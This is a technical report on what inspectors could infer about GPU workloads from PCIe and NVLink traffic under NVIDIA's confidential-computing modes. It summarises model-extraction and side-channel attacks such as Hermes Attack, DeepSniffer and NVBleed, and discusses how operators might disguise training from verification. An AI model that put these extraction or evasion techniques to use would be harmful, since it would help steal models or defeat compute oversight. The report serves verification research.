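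An observer could still recognize repeated reads of a model under the weaker settings. A 16-gigabyte model spans about 240 blocks of 64 MiB, so the observer could see the GPU read the same blocks each time. With the 16 GiB setting, the model would fit into one or two blocks, and the observer could not easily distinguish a second read of the model from a read of nearby data.

Partial header encryption would also make it harder to count kernel launches. If each launch involves a write to a doorbell register, an observer who can read the full address can count the writes to that register. The weakest setting would divide the H100's 16-megabyte register window into 64 blocks, and the observer could tell only which block a write went to. The other three settings would make every register in the window look the same. The observer could still use the size and timing of writes to identify launches,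 but other small register writes might look similar.

The operator's software could misreport whether the feature is on, but an inspector could check by watching the link while the operator copies a large block of data. If the feature is off, the addresses should increase by 256 from one 256-byte write to the next. If it is on, the hidden address bits will look random and the higher bits will change only occasionally.

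Partial header encryption is optional, and NVIDIA has not said whether its GPUs will use it. Chipmakers can already buy designs that include it. Synopsys, for instance, lists it as a feature of its encryption module for PCIe 7.0.

#### Whether a later standard could hide the length

The addresses stay partly readable because switches use them to route packets. The patent proposes routing by stream identifier instead, which would let the sender encrypt almost the entire header, including the length. Another version in the patent would keep the type and length readable but let the operator choose whether to encrypt the requester identifier and request number. Neither proposal is part of the IDE standard that the patent describes.

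A CXL protocol for sharing memory already hides more than PCIe does, leaving only 32 bits of each header readable, according to Makaram and Harriman. It can do this because it has no selective streams, so every switch along the path decrypts the traffic and can read the rest of the header.

Encrypting the length field alone would not hide the size of a transfer, because a packet with 256 bytes of data takes longer to cross the link than one with 32 bytes, and an instrument could measure the difference. The sender would also have to pad short packets or send dummy ones, which would use bandwidth. The total volume is therefore more likely than the addresses to stay measurable through future updates.

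### The three flaws published in December 2025

Four Intel employees found three flaws in the IDE specification, which the industry disclosed together on December 9, 2025. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes them as ways to make a receiver accept old or incorrect data:

- **CVE-2025-9612:** an attacker could reorder packets without the receiver noticing.
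- **CVE-2025-9613:** after a read request timed out, the receiver could accept the wrong data in reply to a later request with the same number.
- **CVE-2025-9614:** packets left over from an earlier session could take effect in a new one.

The flaws mainly concern integrity, and none lets someone who only listens to the link decrypt a payload. An active attacker poses a small risk to confidentiality. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that CVE-2025-9613 and CVE-2025-9614 could cause data to reach the wrong security context, such as a different VM. Both AMD and Intel (2025) rate all three flaws low severity, and Intel says an attack would be complex and require privileged access to the machine.

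CERT/CC lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. The affected products include Intel's Xeon 6 and AMD's EPYC 9005 processors, which could be at the other end of an NVIDIA GPU's PCIe link, so an operator relying on IDE would still need to install the CPU maker's fixes. Even without those fixes, the flaws would not give an inspector who only reads packet headers access to the model.

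## Reading NVLink traffic between GPUs

An instrument on a PCIe link does not capture NVLink traffic between GPUs. This traffic is unencrypted on Hopper's eight-GPU servers. Blackwell encrypts it, but NVIDIA has published much less about how this encryption works than the PCIe standard describes about IDE.

### Hopper's unencrypted links

In Protected PCIe mode, anyone who could record the NVLink traffic could read everything the eight GPUs exchange. When a server splits a model across its GPUs, that traffic includes partial results calculated from users' prompts. During training, it includes gradients, the corrections calculated for the model's weights. Some training programs also divide the weights among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the missing parts when it needs them. An eavesdropper who recorded all the links while such a program made one pass through the model could copy the whole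 model.

NVIDIA's 2023 patent application, *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection*, describes a way to encrypt this traffic, much like the method used between CPU and GPU. A copy engine on the sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer in GPU memory, outside the protected region. A copy engine on the receiving GPU then decrypts it into that GPU's protected region. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the software that verifies Protected PCIe mode, copying through the bounce buffer adds delay and restricts how programs can move data. Protected PCIe mode avoids this step by treating NVLink as trusted.

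A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise the data and calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It lists three obstacles to such an attack: NVLink analyzers are hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary, the attacker would probably need to modify the circuit board, and the probe might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice.

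These obstacles would matter less to an inspector if the operator permitted changes to the board and NVIDIA supplied the analyzer. The operator's reluctance to expose its model would be harder to overcome.

NVIDIA's release notes list some limits that would make the traffic easier to interpret. In Protected PCIe mode, GPUs can communicate directly with each other only over NVLink, and the only supported communication library is NCCL, NVIDIA's software for collectives. The inspector could therefore learn NCCL's usual traffic patterns in advance, although an operator might get unsupported software to work. The mode also lacks multicast, in which a GPU sends one copy of its data and the switch delivers it to several others. Without multicast, the total bytes that GPUs send should match the total they receive, so the inspector can check whether the switch's counters agree.

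### What NVIDIA has published about Blackwell's encryption

Blackwell does not need to send NVLink traffic through the copy engines. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, its NVLink hardware encrypts and decrypts at or near the full speed of the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA uses AES-GCM on every path out of the GPU. That should include NVLink, in which case encryption would not change the length of the data.

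The patents add little. Rogers, Overby and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices*, describe a key that protects data sent between accelerators, but their abstract does not mention headers or routing. In the forum thread on Blackwell, a user who looked for public documentation of the encryption could not find any. Several details that an inspector would need are unpublished:

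| Unpublished detail | Why an inspector would need it |
|---|---|
| Which header fields stay readable | To know whether a tap could read lengths and destinations directly |
| Whether the switch holds any keys | To know whether access to the switch would expose the model |
| How much of the memory address is readable | To know how closely an observer could locate an access |
| Size of the authentication tag, and how many packets share one | To subtract the overhead from a count of all bytes on the link |
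| Whether GPUs pad packets or send dummy ones | To know whether the measured volume is larger than the real volume |

The formats of older NVLink versions offer some guidance. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a packet in the first version as a header, some metadata and up to 256 bytes of data, in units of 16 bytes. NVIDIA did not document the second version's format, so the researchers worked out part of it by copying steadily larger amounts of data between two GPUs and watching a counter of received bytes. The counter rose in steps of 32 bytes, and a new packet started after every 256 bytes. If Blackwell kept these sizes, a 100-byte message would appear as 128 bytes, and a large copy would appear at almost its true size.

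One transfer can also use several links. In the experiment, three links connected the two GPUs, and copies larger than 256 bytes spread across them. An inspector would therefore have to measure all the links between two GPUs, or know how the hardware divides traffic among them.

### What an NVSwitch needs to read

NVIDIA does not say which fields an NVSwitch can read when encryption is on, so we can only infer them from what a switch has to do. The switch receives a packet at one port and forwards it through the port that leads to the right GPU. It must therefore be able to read the destination and detect where the packet ends.

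According to *NVSWITCH AND DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018), the first NVSwitch had 18 ports, and 12 switches connected 16 GPUs. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2018* (2018), a live report on NVIDIA's talk about the chip, notes that NVLink packets carried physical memory addresses, which the switch also used, and that the hardware checked packets for errors on each link along the way. The switch has to determine a packet's length to check it.

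If Blackwell's switches work similarly, an inspector at the switch can read each packet's length and at least part of its address. The switch needs only the part of the address that identifies the destination GPU, so NVIDIA could have encrypted the rest, as partial header encryption does on PCIe.

This reasoning covers what the switch can read, but a tap on the cable might see less. As on PCIe, there are two ways to arrange the encryption:

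- **From GPU to GPU.** As with a selective stream, the switch forwards ciphertext and needs a readable header, which a tap on the link could read too.
- **Link by link.** As with a link stream, the switch could read the model. A tap might not even see packet lengths, because the sender could encrypt the headers and the filler between packets, so that a busy link looked the same as an idle one.

The available evidence suggests that traffic stays encrypted from one GPU to another. NVIDIA's introduction to the Protected PCIe verifier says that in ordinary multi-GPU confidential computing the switches are outside the trust boundary, so data must stay encrypted until it reaches the destination GPU. That passage describes encryption by copy engines, not by Blackwell's newer hardware. But *The Serialized Bridge* describes a B300 mode in which several customers share switches managed by the host.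 If those switches could decrypt the traffic, each customer would have to trust the host.

The lack of multicast is weaker evidence. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks multicast on the B200, which makes sense if a packet encrypted for one GPU is unreadable to the others. But Protected PCIe mode also lacks multicast, even though it doesn't encrypt NVLink, so NVIDIA may have had another reason for blocking it.

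If the switch can read destinations and lengths, it could count the bytes sent between each pair of GPUs. Eight GPUs form 56 pairs, counting each direction separately. The counts would show which GPUs were working together, and on a B300 they could confirm the grouping the host reports. NVIDIA would have to build these counters or disclose any that already exist.

### What the B200 measurements show

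Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s with CC mode on and off. They moved data with both the GPUs' copy engines and arithmetic units. They also tested two collectives, all-reduce and all-to-all. In all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to each of the others.

| Test | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
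| Read by arithmetic units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Write by arithmetic units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Short write, median delay | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The changes in the table are calculated from the measured speeds. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both collectives, which does not match their own figures.

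The speeds in the first four rows are also higher than four GPUs could reach together. VentureBeat lists NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU in a Blackwell rack, half of it in each direction, so four GPUs could send at most 3,600 gigabytes per second. The figures are probably sums of separate tests. Four GPUs form 12 ordered pairs, and 9,170 divided by 12 is 764 gigabytes per second, a plausible speed for one pair. Summing the tests would not change the percentages.

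#### Whether the speeds reveal the packet format

The losses would be consistent with encryption adding a fixed number of bytes to each packet. Suppose that every packet has a 16-byte header and that encryption adds 32 bytes. A packet with 256 bytes of data would grow from 272 to 304 bytes, which lowers the speed by 10.5%. A packet with 128 bytes of data would grow from 144 to 176 bytes, which lowers it by 18.2%. These figures are close to the losses for copy engines and arithmetic units, respectively, so copy engines may use the larger packets and arithmetic units the smaller ones.

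This is only a guess from two numbers, and slightly slow encryption hardware could cause similar losses. If the guess is right, a meter that counted every byte on the link would overestimate the data by a different amount for each kind of transfer. An inspector could test this by asking the operator to send known amounts of data with both kinds of transfer.

The longer delay for short writes may come mostly from submitting work to the GPU rather than from the link. CC mode added 10.8 microseconds to each write, close to the 12 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid found it adds whenever the CPU submits work to a GPU. They changed the whole CC mode between runs, not just NVLink encryption, so their test cannot separate the delay caused by encrypting the link from the delay caused by submitting work.

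#### Training and serving

One of Asad and Grunseid's three training tests was well outside their headline range of 10 to 13%:

| Model and number format | Time per step, CC mode off | Time per step, CC mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

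They explain the 24% by arguing that 8-bit arithmetic makes each step shorter, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But in their results the 8-bit steps were longer than the 16-bit ones, even with CC mode off.

Lower bandwidth cannot account for the whole 24% slowdown either. The largest measured bandwidth loss, 18.3%, would make a transfer take about 22% longer, so even a training step spent entirely on communication would slow by only about 22%. Delays on small messages or slower submission of work must have contributed. An inspector therefore could not use a training run's slowdown to calculate how much data had crossed NVLink.

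In serving, the slowdown depended on how the operator divided the model. Asad and Grunseid tested one model with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's arithmetic across GPUs and needs an all-reduce to combine the results. Its slowdown rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). For another model, which did not split its attention layers this way, the slowdown fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to the encrypted all-reduce traffic, though the tests also differed in model and number of GPUs.

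In NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s, CC mode lowered serving throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%. NVIDIA lists slower work submission and slower copies between CPU and GPU as possible causes, and does not mention NVLink. The tests varied input length and the number of simultaneous requests but not how the model was divided across GPUs, so they do not show how much NVLink encryption contributes to the slowdown.

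These tests all measured the overhead of encryption, mainly as lost speed per byte sent. None tried to read lengths, destinations or timing from the link, and Asad and Grunseid state that they did not examine security. A 16% slowdown in all-reduce therefore doesn't show how much metadata encryption hides, or whether it hides any.

The speed could still help an inspector check the mode. If short writes took 3.7 microseconds on a server declared to be in CC mode, the inspector would have reason to doubt the declaration. A result of 14.5 microseconds would be weaker evidence that CC mode was on, because an operator can easily add a delay.

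### NVBleed: identifying programs from their NVLink traffic

The best evidence that NVLink metadata can identify a workload comes from GPUs that predate Hopper and don't support CC mode. Zhang and colleagues used a server with eight P100s, which have the first version of NVLink, and Google Cloud machines with V100s, which have the second. These servers connected their GPUs directly, without NVSwitches.

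The researchers found two sources of leakage:

- **Contention timing.** Two programs that share a link slow each other down. A spy program on one GPU repeatedly copied 256 bytes from another GPU and timed each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by the other program could lengthen the spy's copy by more than 10%.
- **Readable counters.** The GPUs count the bytes that cross NVLink. Some counters cover only the traffic of the program that reads them, but others include everyone's. When the researchers used the animation program Blender to render five frames, the spy could see five separate bursts.

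Comparing the counters for sent and received data also showed which way the data was moving. When one GPU reads from another, it sends a small request and receives a much larger reply.

The researchers then tested whether the spy could recognize programs. They ran eight molecular simulations and trained ten small neural networks, recording 50 traces of each. They calculated 12 simple statistics from each trace, such as the average and the range, and trained a classifier on 80% of the traces. The table shows the best F1 score on the remaining traces. F1 combines how often an identification is correct with the share of a program's runs that the classifier finds. Random guessing among the 18 programs would score about 6%.

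| GPUs running the program | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Counters improved the result in most cases, but timing alone was enough to identify most programs. However, the classifier only had to distinguish among 18 programs, all of which were in its training data. An operator with something to hide could run a program outside that set. The neural networks were also tiny by current standards. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier.

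#### Leakage between virtual machines

In one test, the spy and its target ran in separate virtual machines (VMs). The researchers rented four V100s from Google and created two VMs with two GPUs each. One VM used Blender to render 50 characters, one at a time. The spy in the other VM read the counters on its own GPU and identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%. The counters changed in a pattern that matched the rendering traffic even though that traffic did not cross the link the spy was monitoring, and the researchers do not explain why.

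This test relied on the counters, because the spy could not send traffic over the other VM's link to create contention. NVIDIA's newer drivers can restrict access to the counters, but the spy controlled its own VM and could install an older driver.

In a separate test of the character attack, the spy could read the counters less often. At one reading per second, the F1 score was still above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. This matters for an inspector's instruments because an operator might agree to provide rounded totals once a second but refuse anything more detailed.

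#### Which leaks CC mode would close

CC mode should close the counter leak, since it disables the GPU's performance counters. Asad and Grunseid also found that the software interface the NVBleed researchers used turns off its own tracing in CC mode. NVIDIA's patent application specifically describes disabling "high-frequency" counters, whether software reads them from inside or outside the VM, so slower counters might stay enabled. A total every minute or hour would be enough for some of an inspector's purposes.

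Encryption does not stop contention, because encrypted packets use a link's bandwidth just as unencrypted ones do. CC mode restricts some of the GPU's precise timers to prevent timing attacks, but the NVBleed spy used a clock in the CPU. Asad and Grunseid also used a GPU timer that still works in CC mode.

The timing attack requires the spy to share NVLink hardware with the victim, and most confidential modes don't let customers share it. In Protected PCIe mode, and when all eight Blackwell GPUs belong to one VM, no other customer has access to the links. In either case, an inspector could use contention only by running a program inside the operator's VM, where the operator could interfere with it. Customers share switches in the B300 mode that divides a server into groups. But according to AnandTech's report, NVSwitch was designed to give every GPU its full bandwidth, so traffic in one group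 might not slow traffic in another. NVBleed leaves NVSwitch to future work.

### When NVLink-C2C replaces PCIe

NVLink-C2C is the short link that joins CPU and GPU in a Vera Rubin rack and in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems. An inspector would not find the packet fields that IDE leaves readable on PCIe.

On the Grace systems, the content may not be encrypted. CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and Grace, an Arm processor, has neither. Unless NVIDIA has added a mode for it, an inspector should expect readable data on both NVLink-C2C and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The operator would then have the same reason to refuse a tap as on a Hopper server.

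Vera Rubin's rack-scale mode is meant to protect both NVLink between GPUs and NVLink-C2C between a CPU and its GPUs, but NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* does not describe the packets. Traffic between GPUs still passes through switches, which should still need to read each packet's destination and length. NVLink-C2C has no switch between the CPU and its GPUs, so no other device needs to read the header, and NVIDIA could encrypt all of it, including the length.

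Transfers are also less distinct over NVLink-C2C. On a PCIe server, a program normally copies a block of data to the GPU before using it. Over NVLink-C2C, the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, a small piece at a time. An observer would then see a stream of short reads instead of one large copy. Reading the same weights twice would double the traffic without adding anything to the GPU's memory, so total traffic would be a poor guide to a model's size.

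The newer links are also too fast for any external instrument to practically record each packet header. VentureBeat lists 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, twice the figure for Blackwell, and 260 terabytes per second for the rack. With 256 bytes of data per packet, one GPU could send and receive about 14 billion packets a second. An inspector would therefore depend on totals kept by the switches or the GPUs.

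A model loaded from a disk or another server still has to cross PCIe to enter the machine, so an instrument there could measure its size once. Afterward, the CPU could keep the model in its own memory and send it to the GPUs any number of times without producing more PCIe traffic.

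## Inferring the workload from sizes, timing and volumes

An inspector with good meters on PCIe and NVLink would have a long record of transfer sizes, times and directions, but would still have to infer what the GPUs were doing. Different workloads can produce similar records, and changing the software settings can greatly alter the record of a single workload. Both problems arise even when the operator runs ordinary software and isn't trying to mislead the inspector.

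### What attackers recovered from unencrypted buses

Researchers first studied these inferences as a way to steal models. *Hermes Attack* (USENIX Security 2021) recovered complete image-recognition models from PCIe traffic. The researchers began by running known models and recording the code that the CPU sent to the GPU for each kernel. Each type of layer used its own kernel, so they could build a database that matched kernel code to layer types.

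They then put a PCIe analyzer between the victim's CPU and GPU and recorded the traffic while the model classified one image. Only 1 to 2% of the packets were useful. Their software sorted the packets, looked up each kernel in the database and copied the weights from the payloads. In tests with three small models on three consumer GPUs, this took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copied models had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images.

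A year earlier, *DeepSniffer*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, recovered the structure of models without reading any data. It assumed the attacker could read only addresses and control messages, so encrypting the data would not stop the attack. The CPU and GPU exchange messages over PCIe when a kernel starts and finishes, which revealed each kernel's running time. Traffic on the bus between the GPU and its memory chips showed how much each kernel read and wrote, and at which addresses.

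A program trained on other models then translated the sequence of kernels into a sequence of layers, and further steps determined the layers' connections and sizes. Without the addresses, the method could reconstruct only models whose layers form a simple chain. It did not recover the weights, but an attacker who knew the structure could fool the victim's model with altered images in 75.9% of attempts, compared with 14.6 to 25.5% for an attacker who did not know it.

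CC mode on a current data-center GPU removes most of what these attacks used:

| Input | Attack that used it | What an observer gets in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code, commands and weights on PCIe | *Hermes Attack* | Ciphertext |
| Order and request numbers of PCIe packets | *Hermes Attack* | Still readable |
| Start and finish times of kernels | Hu and colleagues | Possibly visible as small bursts of packets; untested |
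| Volumes and addresses on the GPU's memory bus | Hu and colleagues | Nothing, because the memory is inside the chip package |

The last row reflects packaging more than encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, but the memory shares a package with the GPU. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting users' prompts, treats the memory as trusted for that reason. The older GPUs had separate memory chips on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the wires.

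Packet sizes and times might be enough for an inspector who only wants to know whether a chip is training or serving, though they would be of little use to a thief who couldn't read the payloads or the memory bus.

### Side channels on newer GPUs

Two studies from late 2026 inferred workloads on newer hardware without reading the victim's data. In both, the observer was another customer on the same machine who measured delays in their own work.

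In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used a GH200, which joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU. They divided the GPU into isolated parts and gave one to a spy and another to a victim. When a program on this GPU has accessed a region of CPU memory 256 times, the NVIDIA driver moves the data to GPU memory. The spy repeatedly triggered such moves with its own data and measured the delay before each one. The spy and the victim shared one driver, so the victim's activity lengthened these delays.

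The researchers recorded 20 language models 100 times each, and their best classifier identified the right model about 94% of the time. It did equally well on 25 other GPU programs and reached 89% on 25 programs that ran only on the CPU. When they trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, with a different driver, accuracy on the language models fell to 72%. That classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. An inspector on PCIe could measure the size of a load directly instead of inferring it from delays.

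The spy could also estimate the combined length of a prompt and its reply, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used 20 prompts, with replies of 9 to 128 tokens, on a single model with 1 billion parameters that handled one request at a time. The estimate worked because longer replies take longer to generate. A commercial server handles many requests at once, so their durations would overlap.

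The paper does not mention CC mode, but it must have been off because the Grace CPU lacks the confidential-VM features that CC mode needs. NVIDIA told the researchers that it considered the leak too coarse-grained to be a security issue.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a spy program on one GPU and the victim on another in the same server. The spy repeatedly read its own pinned buffer in the CPU's memory and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to the same memory, the two competed for one memory controller and the spy's reads slowed down. The victims were language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that kept some of their weights in CPU memory.

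The spy estimated the length of each reply from the length of the slowdown. The estimates ranked the replies almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but only in runs where the spy could tell one request from the next, which it did in six of nine runs with the larger models. When the model determined where a reply ended, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. For sorting replies into short, medium and long, the timing was usually no better than a simple measure of how busy the GPU was.

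The attack failed on vLLM with LMCache, a more typical commercial setup that writes to CPU memory in short bursts. The spy could not even tell whether the model was running.

Nothing in the paper suggests that CC mode was on, and the attack would probably fail if it were. Transfers through an ordinary bounce buffer produced no usable signal in the researchers' tests. The attack also needs pinned memory, and Asad and Grunseid found that their confidential VMs did not support it.

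#### The missing test

No published study appears to have used link metadata to classify workloads on GPUs in CC mode. Gu and colleagues came closest by timing small transfers on an H100, but they did not try to identify a workload. Zhang and colleagues identified programs from NVLink traffic on GPUs without a CC mode. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing, lists side-channel leakage during language model text generation as an open research problem.

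Research on the CPU side could help an inspector with access to the host. *SparSEEty* (2026), a paper on an attack against confidential language-model servers, explains that the host can see when a confidential VM asks for more memory and which disk sectors it reads. According to *OTRO*, the length of each prompt in bytes is also observable. A machine that receives thousands of prompts of varying lengths is probably serving users, whatever its GPU traffic looks like.

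Without a test on the links themselves, the best available guide is a calculation of how much data each kind of workload has to move.

### Training or serving: a worked example

Take a language model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, running on one server with eight GPUs. Its width is 4,096, which means that 4,096 numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

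- Every number on the links takes two bytes, and the overhead of encryption is small enough to ignore.
- In training, the operator uses data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text, and the GPUs add up their gradients once per step. A step takes 7 seconds.
- In serving, the operator uses tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, with two all-reduces per layer. The server processes 10,000 tokens a second, including the prompts.
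- Both workloads use a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends data only to the next one in a circle.

These speeds are plausible for a server with eight B200 GPUs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At 550 trillion operations a second per GPU, about the rate Asad and Grunseid report for a larger model in CC mode, the server would process about 640,000 tokens in a 7-second step. In their serving tests, one B200 in CC mode generated 6,805 tokens a second with Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, so 10,000 tokens a second is a moderate load for eight GPUs.

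#### The all-reduce formula

Suppose that each of *n* GPUs starts with *S* bytes of values and that all of them need the sum. A ring all-reduce has two stages:

1. Each GPU divides its values into *n* equal pieces. In every round it sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds the piece to its own. After *n* − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the finished sum of one piece.
2. The GPUs pass the finished pieces around the circle for another *n* − 1 rounds, until each GPU has all of them.

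Each GPU sends *S*/*n* bytes in each of the 2(*n* − 1) rounds, so it sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes altogether. With eight GPUs, that is 1.75 × *S*.

#### The two averages

Training produces one gradient for each of the 8 billion parameters, or 16 GB in total. Each GPU sends 1.75 × 16 = 28 GB per step, which averages 4 GB per second over 7 seconds.

In serving, each all-reduce combines 4,096 numbers per token, or 8,192 bytes. Each of the 36 layers runs two all-reduces, so the GPUs combine 72 × 8,192 = 589,824 bytes per token. Each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount, or about 1.03 MB per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, each GPU sends an average of 10.3 GB per second.

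Serving moves more data in this example, but ordinary changes could reverse the order. The averages would be equal if serving handled 3,900 tokens a second, or if each training step took 2.7 seconds. An inspector with only a daily total for NVLink therefore could not tell the two apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It says traffic inside a server should show how the operator has divided the work, but probably can't distinguish training from serving, because both benefit from splitting a model across chips.

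Traffic volume also depends on the all-reduce method. If each GPU sent all its values directly to the other seven, it would send 7 × *S* instead of the ring's 1.75 × *S*, and the serving average would rise to 41 GB per second. The serving software in Asad and Grunseid's tests used its own all-reduce routine instead of NCCL's, so an inspector should not assume a ring without checking.

### How the timing of bursts differs

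The averages are similar, but the data moves in pieces of very different sizes. Suppose the server is generating replies for 64 users at once, producing one token per user in each step. It then needs about 156 steps a second, each with 72 all-reduces.

| | Data-parallel training | Tensor-parallel serving |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent by each GPU | 4 GB/s | 10.3 GB/s |
| Sent by each GPU in one all-reduce | 28 GB | 0.92 MB |
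| Time from one all-reduce to the next | 7 seconds | 89 microseconds |

One traffic total per second would be enough for an inspector to see this difference. The training run would show about 28 GB in one reading and almost nothing in the next six. The server would show about 10 GB in every reading, rising and falling with the number of users. Totals for each minute would hide the training cycle, since every reading would contain eight or nine steps.

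Many real training programs send the first gradients while the GPU is still calculating the rest, so that communication does not delay the work. Calculating gradients takes roughly two-thirds of a step, so in a seven-second step the traffic might run at 6 GB per second for 4.7 seconds and then stop for 2.3. The seven-second cycle would still be clear in one-second totals, but an inspector would need more frequent readings for a small model with half-second steps.

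Serving also produces large bursts, because the server must process each prompt before replying. A prompt of 4,000 tokens would make each GPU send about 4.1 GB, and seven such prompts at once would look much like one training step. But users send prompts at irregular times. A burst of the same size every seven seconds, day and night, would be strong evidence of training if the operator was not trying to imitate or disguise training.

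Power measurements can reveal the same cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds it with a Viterbi detector, an algorithm that works out the most likely sequence of hidden states behind noisy readings. An NVLink byte count should show the cycle more directly, since it measures the communication itself, but a power meter works without access to the link.

### When the operator divides the model differently

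Operators commonly use data parallelism for training and tensor parallelism for serving, but they don't have to. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one B200, so an operator could serve eight separate copies, one per GPU, without using NVLink. For training, Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism in two of their three tests and spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model across the GPUs in the third.

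The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements. Training still covers 640,000 tokens in 7 seconds, and serving still handles 10,000 tokens a second.

| Arrangement | Average sent by each GPU | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training, complete copy on each GPU | 4 GB/s | One large burst per step |
| Training, weights divided among GPUs that fetch them when needed | 6 GB/s | A burst for each layer |
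| Training, tensor parallelism | About 190 GB/s | Frequent small bursts |
| Training, pipeline parallelism | Up to 1.5 GB/s | Small transfers in both directions |
| Serving, tensor parallelism | 10.3 GB/s | Frequent small bursts |
| Serving, pipeline parallelism | Up to 0.08 GB/s | Small transfers, almost all in one direction |
| Serving, complete copy on each GPU | None | None |

Tensor-parallel training is the hardest kind of training to distinguish from serving by its traffic pattern, because both run all-reduces in every layer. Serving runs two per layer as the data moves forward through the model, and training adds two more as the gradients move back. The training volume is about 18 times as high as in the serving example, because training has twice as many all-reduces and processes about nine times as many tokens a second. A server working through a large backlog of long documents could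 come close to that volume.

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU. The direction of the traffic is then more useful than its volume for telling training from serving. Serving sends large amounts of data forward and only a few bytes back, to return each new token to the first GPU. Training also sends gradients backward, in about the same quantity as the data it sends forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this difference for enforcement, with network equipment that lets data flow from the chips with early layers to the chips with later ones but not back. According to the paper, this would probably require custom hardware. An inspector could look for the same difference with a meter that counts traffic in each direction separately.

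If NVLink carries no traffic, the GPUs could be idle, serving separate copies of a model, or training eight unrelated small models. PCIe traffic could help distinguish these possibilities.

An inspector would learn more from the traffic if the operator declared how it had divided the model. The inspector could then use that declaration and the model's published or declared dimensions to predict the volume and pattern of traffic, and check whether the measurements matched. This is easier than identifying an unknown workload.

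### Signs on PCIe

A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume after a failure. With a common training method, the checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, four for a precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages that guide the next update. The example model's checkpoint is therefore 96 GB. If the eight GPUs share the save equally, each sends 12 GB to the CPU, which takes about 1.2 seconds at the CC-mode speed of 10 GB per second. If one GPU saves everything, it takes 9.6 seconds.

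A server sends back far less data. At four bytes per token, 10,000 tokens a second come to 40 kilobytes per second, so the server would take 28 days to send as many bytes as one checkpoint contains. If the training program saved a checkpoint every hour, the daily totals would be about 2.3 terabytes for training and 3.5 gigabytes for serving. The daily total on PCIe could therefore distinguish training from serving in this example, although the daily total on NVLink could not.

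However, some servers also move a lot of data over PCIe. Song and colleagues measured one that kept its weights in CPU memory and streamed them to the GPU as needed, with about 58 GB per second going to the GPU and 6 GB per second coming back. The LMCache setup copied stored results from earlier text to CPU memory and peaked at 8.47 GB per second. Either would move more data per day than hourly checkpoints.

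Such servers are less likely in CC mode, because encryption makes PCIe too slow for them to run well. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep weights and stored results on the GPU for this reason. Large outgoing transfers are therefore better evidence of training in CC mode than on an unprotected server, though the inspector should still check their spacing. Checkpoints are usually the same size and come at regular intervals. They are also six times as large as the 16 GB of weights that a server would load.

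Some training leaves much weaker signs. Fine-tuning only 1% of an existing model's parameters would produce 0.28 GB of NVLink traffic per GPU in each step and checkpoints of less than 1 GB. An operator could also save checkpoints rarely or save only the weights. The absence of large outgoing transfers is therefore poor evidence that a chip is not training.

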